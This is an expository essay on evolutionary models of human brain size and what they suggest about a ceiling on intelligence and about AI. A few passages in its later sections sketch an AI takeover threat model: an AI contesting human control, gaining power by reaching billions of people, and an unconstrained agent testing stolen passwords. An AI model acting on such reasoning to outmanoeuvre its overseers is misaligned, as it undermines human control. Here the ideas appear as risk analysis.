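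Competition has the opposite effect at first. Against an equal rival, the woman with the larger brain gains 144 MJ a year, far more than her brain's upkeep. Once everyone has a larger brain, each competitor again wins half the time but uses 40 MJ more a year. Many researchers have proposed that this kind of arms race, in which people competed to outwit one another, drove the growth of the human brain.

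In the model, arms races did not produce stable brains of human size. With the exponential curve, some competition between individuals produced brains larger than ours in smaller bodies. More frequent competition could make energy so hard to obtain that the best strategy was to stop growing the brain and reproduce early. When groups competed and their members cooperated a lot, brain size could rise for a while and then cycle or collapse.

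This is evidence against the version of the arms-race theory in which rivals compete only for energy. Winners in the model get food, but not more mates or protection for their children. Gaining mates and protection as well might support a larger brain than food alone could.

### A by-product of selection on fertility

The 2017 and 2018 versions of the model predicted the endpoint of evolution but not the path to it. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) modelled that path by following a population as one mutation after another spread through it. In the model, the population started from an ancestor of roughly australopithecine size, and adult brain mass rose from about 0.6 kilograms to 1.3 when people faced more challenges alone and the returns to learning changed from strongly to weakly diminishing.

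González-Forero also separated the direct effect of each trait on fitness from its effects through other traits. Only follicles had a direct effect. In the model, two women of the same age with the same number of follicles have the same fertility and chance of surviving, even if one has a larger brain. Larger brains evolved because mutations that put more energy into the brain during childhood also led to more follicles later. González-Forero therefore describes the larger brain as a by-product of selection on fertility.

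In this model, the brain is a by-product in the sense that it affects fitness only through the follicles. It is still useful, because it gains skill, and skill obtains the energy that follicles need. A heart would be a by-product in the same sense if it affected fitness only by supplying the follicles with blood. The redness of blood is a by-product in a different sense, because it results from the molecule that carries oxygen, and people would be no worse off if that molecule were green.

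The result also follows from how the model defines fitness. Survival is constant and fertility depends only on follicles, so nothing else can directly affect fitness. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) acknowledges that this is "perhaps trivial in hindsight". It cites evidence that many of the genes active in the brain are also active in the testis, and that genes associated with skull shape are especially active in the female reproductive system. This overlap is compatible with the paper's account but does little to confirm it, because the model links brain size and fertility through the energy that skill obtains.

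When brain size stopped increasing at the end of the simulation, more skill would still have increased fitness, once its effects on other traits are counted. But genes in the model control only how a female divides energy among her tissues, and no small change in that division could raise her skill without reducing her fertility in some other way by at least as much as the added skill increased it. A slightly smaller brain would also have increased fitness if everything else could have adjusted to it, but no available mutation produced that combination either.

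The final brain size also depended on the population's starting point, as well as on the benefits and drawbacks of a larger brain. Under the conditions that best matched living people, the descendants of an ancestor with a large body evolved brains of human size. The descendants of one ancestor with a small body lost their brains almost entirely.

Selection was still necessary. González-Forero generated a million random sets of genes and calculated the body that each would produce. About 4% of the sets produced a body that did not waste away, and none of these produced brain and body sizes in the range of humans and their extinct relatives.

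### How well the model fits

The researchers adjusted parts of the model to match the outcome they wanted to explain. They took 12 values from measurements, including the energy that brain tissue uses. They chose others by hand, including those for learning, a mother's help and the returns of learning, until the model's growth curves roughly matched those of living people. They then picked the mixture of challenges that best matched adult brain and body size. The match is therefore weak evidence that our ancestors faced nature alone 60% of the time.

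The energy use of memory is especially uncertain. The researchers' only estimate came from cells in the rat cerebellum and ranged from 32 to about 12,600 MJ per terabyte a year, and they used values near the bottom of that range. Uncertainty in even the best-measured quantities affects the predicted brain size. In another set of measurements, maintaining a kilogram of brain takes 342 MJ a year instead of 313, which could make the predicted brain up to 140 grams lighter when people face only challenges from nature.

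Predictions the researchers did not tune for are a better test, and the results are mixed. The model reproduces the brain and body sizes of six species of the genus *Homo*, but most of them require a different mixture of challenges. It fits three small-brained species less well: *Homo floresiensis*, *Homo naledi* and *Australopithecus afarensis*. It correctly predicts that later, larger-brained species took longer to finish growing their brains. However, if each step represents about 11,500 years, the adult brain sizes of *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals evolve much earlier in the simulation than they appear in the fossil record. The simulated brain of *Homo habilis* also swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram, which González-Forero and Gómez-Robles consider unlikely.

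Three simplifications limit what the model can establish:

- **Reproduction.** Every individual is a female who produces genetic copies of herself. The model therefore cannot test whether brains grew because males competed for mates, as some other models propose.
- **Survival.** Everyone has the same risk of death, 3.4% a year, however clever she is. This gives a newborn a 60% chance of reaching 15, the same as among Kaplan and Robson's foragers. But a large brain cannot help anyone escape a predator or live longer, although large-brained female guppies did survive predators better.
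- **Birth.** Newborns have the same brain size in every simulated species. The model therefore leaves out any danger that a larger head adds to childbirth.

The model omits any survival benefit, which would favour larger brains, and difficult births, which would favour smaller ones. Because the researchers adjusted the model to produce the right brain size without either factor, it cannot show how much each one mattered.

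The model also assumes an upper limit on efficiency, which matters for the question of diminishing returns. A woman with 4 TB of skill who obtains food alone already gets about 91% of the maximum energy, so even unlimited skill could raise her energy by only about 10%. Real people have raised the maximum itself by cooking, farming and irrigating dry land. The model holds the maximum fixed for a body of a given size, so its steep fall in returns just above the human level results from this assumption.

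### Knowledge learned from other people

The results of these models depend heavily on the change from strongly to weakly diminishing returns, but the models don't explain why that change happened. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture was responsible. A person who has to work everything out alone soon runs out of useful things she can discover, but she can keep improving for longer if other people teach her what earlier generations learned.

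The timing gives this suggestion some support. In the best matches, returns become weakly diminishing after *Homo erectus* and before *Homo heidelbergensis*. Stone tools became more complex in roughly the same period, and people seem to have begun using fire and working wood more regularly. But the researchers chose a curve for each species and then inferred culture from it, and the model itself includes no teaching or imitation.

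*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, models culture explicitly. Its simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals. Each individual inherits a brain size, which limits how much knowledge they can hold, and a tendency to learn alone or from others. Individuals first learn alone or from a parent. Some then learn more, alone or from knowledgeable members of the parents' generation. Individuals may then move to another group, and those who survive have offspring. Larger brains make survival less likely, while knowledge makes it more likely and allows a group to support more members.

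Almost all individuals in such a world could start out learning alone. But a group that copies accurately can build up much more knowledge than anyone could discover in a lifetime. Suppose each generation passes on a fraction f of what it knows and discovers d new units of knowledge. Total knowledge K stops growing when the new discoveries only replace what people forget:

K = fK + d, so K = d / (1 − f)

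If each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on half of what it knows, knowledge levels off at 2 units. If it passes on 90%, knowledge levels off at 10 units, and at 95% it levels off at 20. This calculation is not part of the simulation, but it shows why small improvements in teaching can greatly increase what a population knows.

Brain size can limit the gain from better transmission. If a brain can hold only 15 units of knowledge, improving transmission from 90% to 95% raises knowledge from 10 units to 15 instead of 20. A mutation for a larger brain is then more useful than before, because there is more knowledge to fill the extra space. Larger brains let the group keep more knowledge, which favours still larger brains. Muthukrishna and colleagues think this kind of feedback loop explains why human brains grew so quickly, though in their simulation it starts only under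 a narrow range of conditions.

Their model leads to several predictions:

- Species should rely heavily on learning from others only if they can copy accurately, compared with how well they learn alone.
- Very heavy reliance also requires contact with many individuals who know different amounts, so that learners can pick the best teachers.
- Brains should be larger where knowledge brings greater benefits, for example where a little skill gives access to a lot of food.
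- Species that learn from others should tend to have larger brains, larger groups and longer childhoods.
- A species that depends on shared knowledge should evolve smaller brains if copying becomes less accurate or individuals lose access to good teachers.

Comparisons between species support some of the expected links between brain size, group size and social learning. But as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out about such comparisons in general, larger brains may have evolved for some other reason and then made larger groups possible. Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation can't confirm that larger brains and more knowledge are useful, because they assumed this when they built it.

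The two models appear to conflict because a skilled partner makes a large brain less useful in González-Forero's model, while skilled neighbours make it more useful in the cultural model. Both effects can occur. A neighbour who shares the meat she has hunted gives others less reason to learn to hunt, but if she teaches them how to hunt, a brain that can learn the skill becomes more valuable. The net effect depends on whether people mainly share food or knowledge.

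### How much there is to learn

In these models, how quickly the returns to a larger brain fall depends on how much there is to learn, as well as on the brain itself. In González-Forero's model, skill rises in proportion to brain mass with either curve, but the returns fall because each new skill brings in less food than the last. In the cultural model, extra brain capacity is useless once a person has learned everything she can discover or copy, and becomes useful again when the group learns something new.

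Neither model shows how quickly returns fell for our ancestors. Finding out would require measuring how much more food people obtained as they learned more, in societies with different amounts of shared knowledge. Existing figures on foragers' hunting returns do not separate the value of each additional skill.

A group's knowledge can also keep growing after its members' brains have stopped getting larger. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that when difficult births or other limits prevent further brain growth, people can divide knowledge among specialists, teach it more accurately in schools and postpone having children to spend longer learning. If each of 100 people can hold 15 units of knowledge and half of that is common to everyone, the group can hold up to 757.5 units. The group could hold more if its members had larger brains or if it added specialists.

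## What human evolution says about a ceiling on intelligence

Models of brain evolution have to assume how quickly the returns to learning fall. Fossil skulls are more direct evidence because they show roughly how large the brain was at each stage as human ancestors became more intelligent. In his 2013 essay, Yudkowsky argued from this record that the returns to intelligence did not diminish sharply as human brains evolved.

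### A better algorithm and a larger brain

Suppose a mutation improves how the brain's neurons process information, so that a smaller brain can do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. The saved energy can go to other organs or to more brain tissue. Yudkowsky reasons that if extra cognition added much less fitness than before, or extra neurons added much less cognition, selection would favour the smaller brain. But brains grew in hominins, the group made up of humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. He concludes that neither return was diminishing sharply.

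The curves used earlier show how steep a decline this argument rules out. Suppose that each unit of cognition costs c, measured in fitness. Selection stops at the amount x where the marginal benefit B′(x) equals c, so the total cost of the brain is

c × x = x × B′(x)

A better algorithm lowers c and raises x. The total cost then rises or falls with x × B′(x). The brain therefore shrinks only if the marginal benefit falls faster than 1/x, which means that doubling the amount of cognition cuts the marginal benefit by more than half.

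If each unit of x uses 2 units of energy, the benefit minus the energy used is greatest at x = 4 for both the logarithmic benefit 10 ln(1 + x) and the saturating benefit 50x/(1 + x). A 5% saving lowers the energy per unit to 1.9. On the logarithmic curve, the optimum rises to 4.26 and total energy use rises from 8 to 8.1, so a brain that used 20% of the body's energy would grow until it used 20.25%. On the saturating curve, the optimum rises only to 4.13 and total energy use falls to 7.85, so the brain would shrink until it used 19.6%.

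Brain growth is thus evidence against a steep fall in returns to intelligence, but not against diminishing returns in general. Brains would also have grown if returns had been logarithmic, with each doubling of cognition adding roughly the same benefit.

The step from an ape's abilities to a person's took only a modest increase in brain size, since human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky also concludes that this counts against any theory in which each equal step in cognition always takes many times more hardware than the one before.

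The inference from growth rests on the assumption that better algorithms enlarged the brain, but more accessible energy could have done so too. If cooking made calories easier to obtain, each gram of brain would have taken less effort to feed while doing the same work, and the brain would have grown on either curve. Halving that effort from 2 to 1 raises the optimal brain size from 4 to 9 on the logarithmic curve and from 4 to 6.1 on the saturating one. *Thermal constraints on Middle Pleistocene hominin brain evolution and cognition* (2025) gives an explanation of this kind. It reports that brain volumes rose markedly after 400,000 years ago, about when hearths became widespread at high latitudes, and suggests that fire partly freed hominins from a limit that temperature had placed on their brains.

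Yudkowsky thinks that algorithms mattered more. The size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, as it did in the guppies, so he argues that evolution would probably have produced people much sooner if an early hominin's brain had needed only to become larger. The argument is plausible but not decisive, since the food supply may also have taken millions of years to improve.

### Did each gain take longer than the last?

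If improvements to the brain had become steadily less useful, its evolution should have slowed down. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the size of the population. In a population of 10,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 1% has a 2% chance of spreading and takes about 1,840 generations. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% has a 0.2% chance and takes about 18,400 generations, or 460,000 years at 25 years per generation.

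Yudkowsky sees no such slowdown, noting that *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*. His claim can be checked for brain size against the averages in *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* (2026), from which the last two columns of the table are calculated.

| Species | Average age (million years) | Average brain volume (cm³) | Growth per million years since the row above (cm³) | Growth per million years since the row above (%) |
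|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.23 | 457 | – | – |
| *Homo habilis* | 1.82 | 609 | 108 | 23 |
| *Homo erectus* | 0.96 | 949 | 395 | 67 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 0.29 | 1,282 | 498 | 57 |
| *Homo sapiens* (fossils) | 0.04 | 1,469 | 748 | 72 |

Growth in cubic centimetres sped up at every step, while percentage growth stayed roughly steady after *Homo habilis*. The figures are rough because these species may not form a single line of descent, some of the averages come from fewer than ten skulls, and *Homo erectus* survived for well over a million years.

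Larger analyses found that brain growth did not taper off over this period, but they differ on its pattern. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, based on 193 fossils, found very slow growth until about two million years ago and much faster growth afterwards. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found from 285 skulls that brains grew relative to bodies within each species, and faster in the more recent ones. *An economic model and evidence of the evolution of human intelligence* describes long periods without change, separated by sudden jumps. The largest *Homo erectus* skull in its sample held about 1,070 cm³, and the Bodo skull from Ethiopia, which is about 600,000 years old and belongs to a later species, held 1,250 cm³.

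Returns to intelligence could have fallen despite steady growth if selection on intelligence became stronger. Yudkowsky thinks selection probably did strengthen, because the more hominins used their brains, the more their success depended on them. But he argues that however strong selection was overall, each mutation still had to bring a substantial advantage to be likely to spread. That advantage is reproductive, however, and a small gain in ability can bring a large gain in offspring if rivals are competing for the same prize.

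He also points out that people have no close competitors. Many species are poisonous, and none has taken over the world by having far better poison than the rest. If the returns to improving a brain fell steeply, other species should likewise have had time to come close to the leader. But people did have close competitors until about 40,000 years ago. Neanderthal brains averaged 1,410 cm³ in the 2026 data, only 4% less than those of *Homo sapiens* fossils. Neanderthals inherited much of that size from an ancestor they shared with us, so they are not an independent case of catching up. Still, because they disappeared, the present gap is a poor guide to how evolution usually goes.

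### The last 300,000 years

Jeffrey Stibel examined about 800 skull measurements in *Did increasing brain size place early humans at risk of extinction?* and found that human brain size increased more slowly after about 300,000 years ago and peaked about 100,000 years ago (described in Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs*). Since then, brains have been larger in cold periods than in warm ones, which Stibel attributes partly to the difficulty of keeping a large brain cool.

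Many anthropologists think that human brains have shrunk. *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) lists 19 studies that found a decrease, averaging 8.5%. In its own data, 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from between 300,000 and 11,700 years ago have an average brain volume of 1,458 cm³ and show no trend over that period, whereas people today average about 1,330 cm³. An earlier analysis by the same team dated the decrease to between 5,000 and 3,000 years ago.

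Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski re-examined that earlier analysis and found no decrease. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, Villmoare concluded that brain size has not changed in 30,000 years and probably not in 300,000. He and Grabowski had averaged the skull measurements from each century before looking for a trend. *Human brains have shrunk* objects that this method gives one unusual skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds of skulls from a well-sampled one.

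The two sides of this dispute agree that the brains of our species did not grow, which matters more for the question of a ceiling than the dispute itself. At 500 cm³ per million years, they would have gained 150 cm³ in 300,000 years, slightly more than the standard deviation among the 136 skulls. A rise of that size should be visible, although the skulls are unevenly spread over time. Püschel and colleagues, however, found growth within *Homo sapiens* before the end of the last ice age. Their statistical model estimates each species' trend partly from the trends in other species, which may explain some of the disagreement.

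Difficult births do not easily explain why human brains stopped getting larger. One group of Neanderthals had an average endocranial volume of 1,567 cm³, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, and many living people with much larger heads than average were born safely. Yudkowsky infers that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in recent evolution. He concedes in a footnote that the returns to intelligence may have levelled off so much that better algorithms now lead to smaller brains.

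*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues that people acquired a new way of thinking, in which they break the world down into mental symbols and rearrange them to imagine how things might be. Brains later shrank from an average of 1,499 cm³ in 29 skulls from the period when people were painting caves. Yudkowsky treats the earlier growth of brains after an improved algorithm as evidence that returns to intelligence were not falling steeply. Anyone who accepts that inference should also accept this later shrinkage as evidence of steeply falling returns, since it too followed an improved algorithm.

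The best reply is that the return on brain tissue fell, but the return on cognition did not. Stibel thinks that people shifted mental work into tools, language and shared customs, which he calls "cognitive offloading". Someone who can ask a neighbour or consult a tally needs to remember less. The ancient DNA fits this reply, since variants associated with test performance became more common over the past ten thousand years, while variants associated with brain volume showed no sign of selection. Smaller bodies may account for part of the shrinkage, but *Shrunken Social Brains?* notes that brains shrank more than expected from the change in body size.

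### Being cleverer than the neighbours

Hominin brains may instead have grown through an arms race over mates, food or status, with no overall gain. Yudkowsky accepts that this would weaken his argument. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, someone who is only slightly cleverer can have many more children. A machine working on a scientific problem gets no such large reward for being slightly better. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* suggests that such competition could even explain why Neanderthals died out, because their large brains may have helped individuals reproduce while using energy they needed to survive.

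How much this objection matters depends on how intelligence helped people compete. If clever people won mates by being amusing, the growth of the brain is little guide to what intelligence can achieve. But if they won by deceiving rivals, forming alliances and planning raids, then extra intelligence remained useful even against opponents who were nearly as intelligent. An AI system that people were trying to control would also be in a contest, and an advantage over its opponents would be enough to make it dangerous, even if it was little better than they were at curing diseases. There is some reason to doubt that rivalry was the main cause of the brain's growth, since contests over food did not produce stable brains of human size in González-Forero and Gardner's model.

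### Bigger bodies

Brain growth would also reveal little about the value of cognition if it were a side effect of something else. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* proposes that brains grew because bodies did, since larger animals generally have larger brains. Hominins may have grown larger because they managed food and other resources better.

The averages for each species allow a rough test of whether body size explains the growth in brain size. Across living primates other than humans, brain volume rises as about the 0.8 power of body mass. *Homo erectus* was 67% heavier than *Homo habilis*, so this rule predicts a brain 51% larger, and the actual difference was 56%. Body size could explain nearly all of that step. But *Homo sapiens* fossils come from people only 6% heavier than *Homo erectus*. The rule predicts a brain 5% larger, and the actual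 difference was 55%. The palaeoanthropologist Amélie Beaudet likewise told New Scientist that at some stage body mass stopped increasing much while brain size continued to rise (Barras, 2024).

Brains could also shrink with bodies. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island until roughly 60,000 years ago, had a brain of 417 cm³, about the size of a chimpanzee's. This was the size expected for its body, based on other species of *Homo*. Archaeologists have found *H. floresiensis* remains with stone tools and butchered animals.

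In González-Forero's model, the large brain is a by-product of selection on fertility, but it is still useful because it obtains more energy than it uses. Selection would tend to remove a by-product that used a fifth of the body's energy without any benefit, unless whatever caused it was very valuable and could not evolve without it.

### If more intelligence is better, why did it not evolve?

Even if human brains stopped growing because more intelligence no longer gave a net advantage, the reason may not apply to machines. One way to examine whether it does is the evolutionary optimality challenge, the question of why a proposed enhancement has not already evolved. Bostrom and Sandberg define an enhancement as an intervention that makes some part of a person work better than it normally does in good health, or that adds a new ability. A proposal with no good answer to the challenge probably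 has a hidden drawback. There are three kinds of answer, and each has a version for software.

Evolution adapted people to life as hunter-gatherers, and some of the trade-offs they faced have since changed. Hard thinking lowers blood glucose by about 5% within 15 minutes, and raising blood glucose improves performance on demanding tasks. A treatment that gave the brain more fuel would therefore have an obvious drawback for a hungry forager but almost none for someone with plenty of food. The case for a drug that reduces the need for sleep is weaker. Sleep saves energy, but it also has other, poorly understood functions that plentiful food does not replace.

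This answer works well for software when we know what the biological obstacle is. The width of the pelvis doesn't limit the size of a program, and the program's owner can buy more electricity. The example of sleep is a reason for caution about obstacles we don't understand. If brains also stopped growing for a reason nobody has identified, such as the difficulty of coordinating any very large network, software might face the same difficulty.

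**Value discordance** arises because natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, while people want other things. Bostrom and Sandberg compare altering people to suit those wants to turning a BMW into a device for collecting rainwater. A mediocre mechanic who could never have designed the car could still do this, because he is not trying to make a better car.

The benefits of intelligence may have levelled off for our ancestors because they had few opportunities to use it. A forager who could have worked out the laws of motion would probably have had no more children as a result. Influence over other people was more useful, but in a band of 50, even the most persuasive person could win the help of only 49 others. An AI system connected to the internet can reach billions of people and machines, so the same skill could bring it far more power.

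**Evolutionary restrictions.** Evolution cannot reach some designs. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient, and ATP synthase, the molecule that makes the cell's fuel, contains one. But almost no larger wheels have evolved, because a partly formed wheel is useless and evolution cannot plan ahead. Yudkowsky adds that complicated machinery has to evolve in sequence. If one mutation helps only in combination with another, the other must become common before selection can favour the first. This may be why human brains so closely resemble enlarged chimpanzee brains after millions of years of selection. An engineer can change many parts at once and keep a design that does not work yet.

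Yudkowsky infers that improving intelligence should be easier for engineers than it was for evolution at every level. He would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build the equivalent of *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, since evolution covered the second stretch far faster than the first. Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious. Evolution has often achieved with primitive means what modern technology cannot, so they want a specific reason to think that a tool unavailable to evolution would let engineers do better.

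Software has exact memory, exact copying and signals much faster than a neuron's. But its developers still face some of evolution's restrictions. They train a neural network by adjusting its parameters in many small steps, each meant to improve slightly on the last, and they still find many larger design changes by trial and error.

### What geniuses show about the limit

Differences among people are further evidence that the average human is not at a limit. Von Neumann was far more productive than most scientists, though his brain does not seem to have been much larger than average. A brain that fits in an ordinary skull and is fed by an ordinary diet can therefore be much more capable than average. Size alone evidently contributes little, since some people have brains 25% larger than average and none of them is superintelligent.

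A machine as clever as an average person might still need large changes to match von Neumann, as Grace (2015) argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. Grace compares people to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which may barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Mending a tank takes an afternoon, but inventing a rocket car might take two centuries. Harmful mutations arise constantly and selection removes them only gradually, so most people may carry many small faults that von Neumann happened to lack. In that case, he had the same design as everyone else, with fewer faults. His abilities show that this design can do more than it usually does, but not how hard it would be to improve the design itself.

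The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is also a poor guide to how hard it is to produce, because only planets where it evolved have anyone to observe the result. Suppose that thousands of burglars each have five hours to open five locks, and that each lock takes much longer than five hours on average. The few who succeed will have opened the locks at roughly even intervals, even if one lock is ten times harder than another. Yudkowsky, drawing on work by Robin Hanson, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, argues that extremely unlikely steps in the history of life should likewise be far apart. One therefore probably didn't occur in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and humans. This suggests that there is probably no great barrier just below the human level that our ancestors passed only by luck, but it has no bearing on barriers above that level.

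### Abilities that can be too strong

In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig (2011) offer a different reason to expect a ceiling. They argue that many mental traits have a best level, beyond which more is worse. Drugs that improve attention or memory often harm performance on the same task above a certain dose. Improving one ability can also damage another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria described a man who could memorise long tables of numbers but had trouble recognising faces, because he noticed how much each face changed from one moment to the next.

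Some of these peaks come from the brain's chemistry. A stimulant changes the level of signalling molecules across large parts of the brain, and the best level for one circuit may be too high for another. There is no reason to expect software to have peaks of this kind.

Other peaks come from the task, and no change of hardware removes them. Suppose that a forager wants to know how many ripe berries a patch contains. The true number drifts at random from day to day with a variance of 1, and her daily counts have errors with a variance of 6. Each day she moves her estimate by a fraction a of the gap between it and the new count. In the long run, the average squared error of her estimate is

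((1 − a)² + 6a²) / (a(2 − a))

The error is smallest, at 2, when she moves a third of the way each day. It rises to 4.6 if she moves a tenth of the way, because she is slow to notice real changes, and to 4.9 if she moves nine-tenths, because she reacts to her own miscounts. A computer that estimated the number in the same way would also do best at a third.

Learning speed is a setting, however, and a more intelligent agent can choose it better. It can learn quickly where the world changes fast and slowly where its information is poor. The pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association and lived longer may have learned at a good speed for their wood, so their survival is compatible with intelligence being useful there. The ability to choose the right speed has no such peak, beyond which more of it would do harm. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an ideal reasoner never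 expects to do worse by considering more evidence if the evidence is free. His result does not cover the time that thinking takes, or contests in which an opponent reacts to what the reasoner knows.

Conflicts between abilities are also easier to avoid in software. Training a model heavily on one task can make it worse at others, much as an extraordinary memory for detail seems to have made it harder for Luria's patient to recognise faces. But a developer can keep the versions from before and after that training and use whichever suits the task, which a person can't do. The peaks that hold for any mind therefore limit particular traits more than they limit intelligence as a whole.

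### Has intelligence proved its value?

Intelligence may not be much of an advantage. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, David Klotz argues that people judge success by the things intelligence is good at, such as technology, and that a neutral measure would be how long a form of life lasts. By that measure, general intelligence has not proved to be an advantage. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Crocodilians have existed for about 250 million years, sharks for over 400 million, and horseshoe crabs for over 450 million, about 1,500 times as long as humans. Cyanobacteria, which have no nervous system, have lasted for at least 2.7 billion years.

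The comparison is unfair because it sets one species against whole groups of species. The four species of horseshoe crab alive today are not the ones that lived 450 million years ago. A fairer comparison would match *Homo sapiens* with one species of horseshoe crab, or all horseshoe crabs with all mammals, which have existed for more than 200 million years. Every living species also has ancestors going back to early life, so our lineage is as old as that of the cyanobacteria.

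The 300,000-year figure for humans is also how long they have existed so far, not how long they will last. Having lived for less time doesn't show that a healthy three-year-old is less robust than her grandmother. Klotz agrees that 300,000 years is too short to settle the matter, and that looking only at surviving groups introduces a bias, since many unintelligent lineages have died out. He claims only that the value of general intelligence is unproven.

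Klotz treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago wiped out about three-quarters of all species. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Mammals evolved larger brains only afterwards, as they spread into the places the dinosaurs had left. But no species alive at the time had anything like human intelligence, so the extinction cannot show whether such intelligence would have helped a species survive, and he admits that a sufficiently intelligent species might deflect an asteroid.

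Klotz also cites Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues' finding that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction. One member of that team, Manuela González-Suárez, told Inside Science that humans are the best example of an exception, because people are very good at living long and keeping their children alive. She also said that large brains do not seem to endanger birds, possibly because they do not slow birds' reproduction. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* reports the opposite pattern for the ice-age extinctions, in which the mammals that died out had smaller brains than survivors of a similar size.

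How long a species survives is the wrong measure of diminishing returns to intelligence, because a species can last for ages, as horseshoe crabs have, without having much effect on anything else. People could exterminate horseshoe crabs, which pose no such threat to people.

Klotz's most persuasive point is that intelligence creates new ways for a species to destroy itself. People took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. He argues that artificial general intelligence could repeat the pattern faster, even if its goals matched ours, because any mind that can change the world so much may change it in ways it did not foresee. He may well be right, but the danger exists only because intelligence has given people so much power. The people who built the first nuclear weapons had brains no larger than those of their ancestors 300,000 years earlier,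 so their far greater power came mainly from knowing more and working together in larger numbers.

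## How much more a smarter agent achieves

Most of the biological drawbacks of intelligence don't apply to software, which leaves the benefits to consider. How much more a smarter agent achieves depends on the task.

In noughts and crosses, careful play always earns at least a draw, and a child can learn to play that way in an afternoon. Even the most intelligent player possible could not then beat that child. In this game, extra intelligence stops helping well below the level of an ordinary adult.

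Prediction often has a softer limit. In a chaotic system like the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, which takes ten days. Measuring today's weather ten times as accurately would add 3.3 days, and another tenfold improvement would add another 3.3. Greater intelligence doesn't slow the growth of these errors, but a more intelligent forecaster can choose plans that depend less on forecasts. A pilot doesn't need to predict each gust of wind, because she can correct the aircraft's course afterwards.

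Small improvements matter more than they seem to in a task with many steps. The table covers the case where one mistake ruins the task and mistakes are independent.

| Mistakes per step | Success at one step | Success at 100 steps | Steps the agent can finish half of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 1% | 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

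As an agent gets smarter, its score on a single step soon nears 100% and can hardly rise further. But each tenfold cut in its error rate per step lets it finish tasks ten times as long.

The outcome of a contest depends on the difference in skill between the players, however good both are. A player who wins 55% of single rounds wins a best-of-101 match about 84% of the time and a best-of-1,001 match more than 99.9% of the time. An investor who makes thousands of trades can therefore profit from a slight advantage, as long as no single loss ruins her.

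### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a way to think about such differences. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from 2024, he suggests studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" as economists study the marginal returns to labour or land. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Intelligence may likewise achieve little more until something else becomes more plentiful. Amodei lists five limiting factors:

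- The outside world has its own speed, so even a fast thinker has to wait for experiments.
- Data can be scarce. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments slow things down, as with the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how many transistors fit reliably on a square centimetre of chip.

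Amodei expects smarter agents to find ways around many of these limits over time. An agent might invent a test in a dish to replace an experiment on live animals, or help build a larger particle accelerator. He rejects the view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, though he says careful thinkers such as the economist Tyler Cowen have raised it as a serious concern.

His main example is biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. He thinks so partly because the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and because many of them could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to use it for editing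 genes.

Neither reason is conclusive. A scientist who makes one great discovery attracts money and good students, which help them make another. And a missed opportunity looks more obvious in hindsight, when few people remember the equally promising leads that came to nothing.

The limits Amodei lists constrain a hostile agent less than a well-behaved one. He expects a well-behaved AI to respect laws and avoid harming people, but concedes that this doesn't apply to an AI without such aims. The other limits also weaken in a conflict. For example, an agent that has stolen a password can learn within a second whether it works, while an agent that wants to cure cancer has to wait for clinical trials.

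### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, argued in 2017 that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly make themselves more intelligent, is impossible. He described the brain as one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and concluded that the bottleneck is now the environment, not the brain (quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*). He also argued that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence greater than itself (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018).

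Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, denied that a master algorithm for general intelligence could exist. He claimed that a program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others, so a capable mind has to combine many specialised programs.

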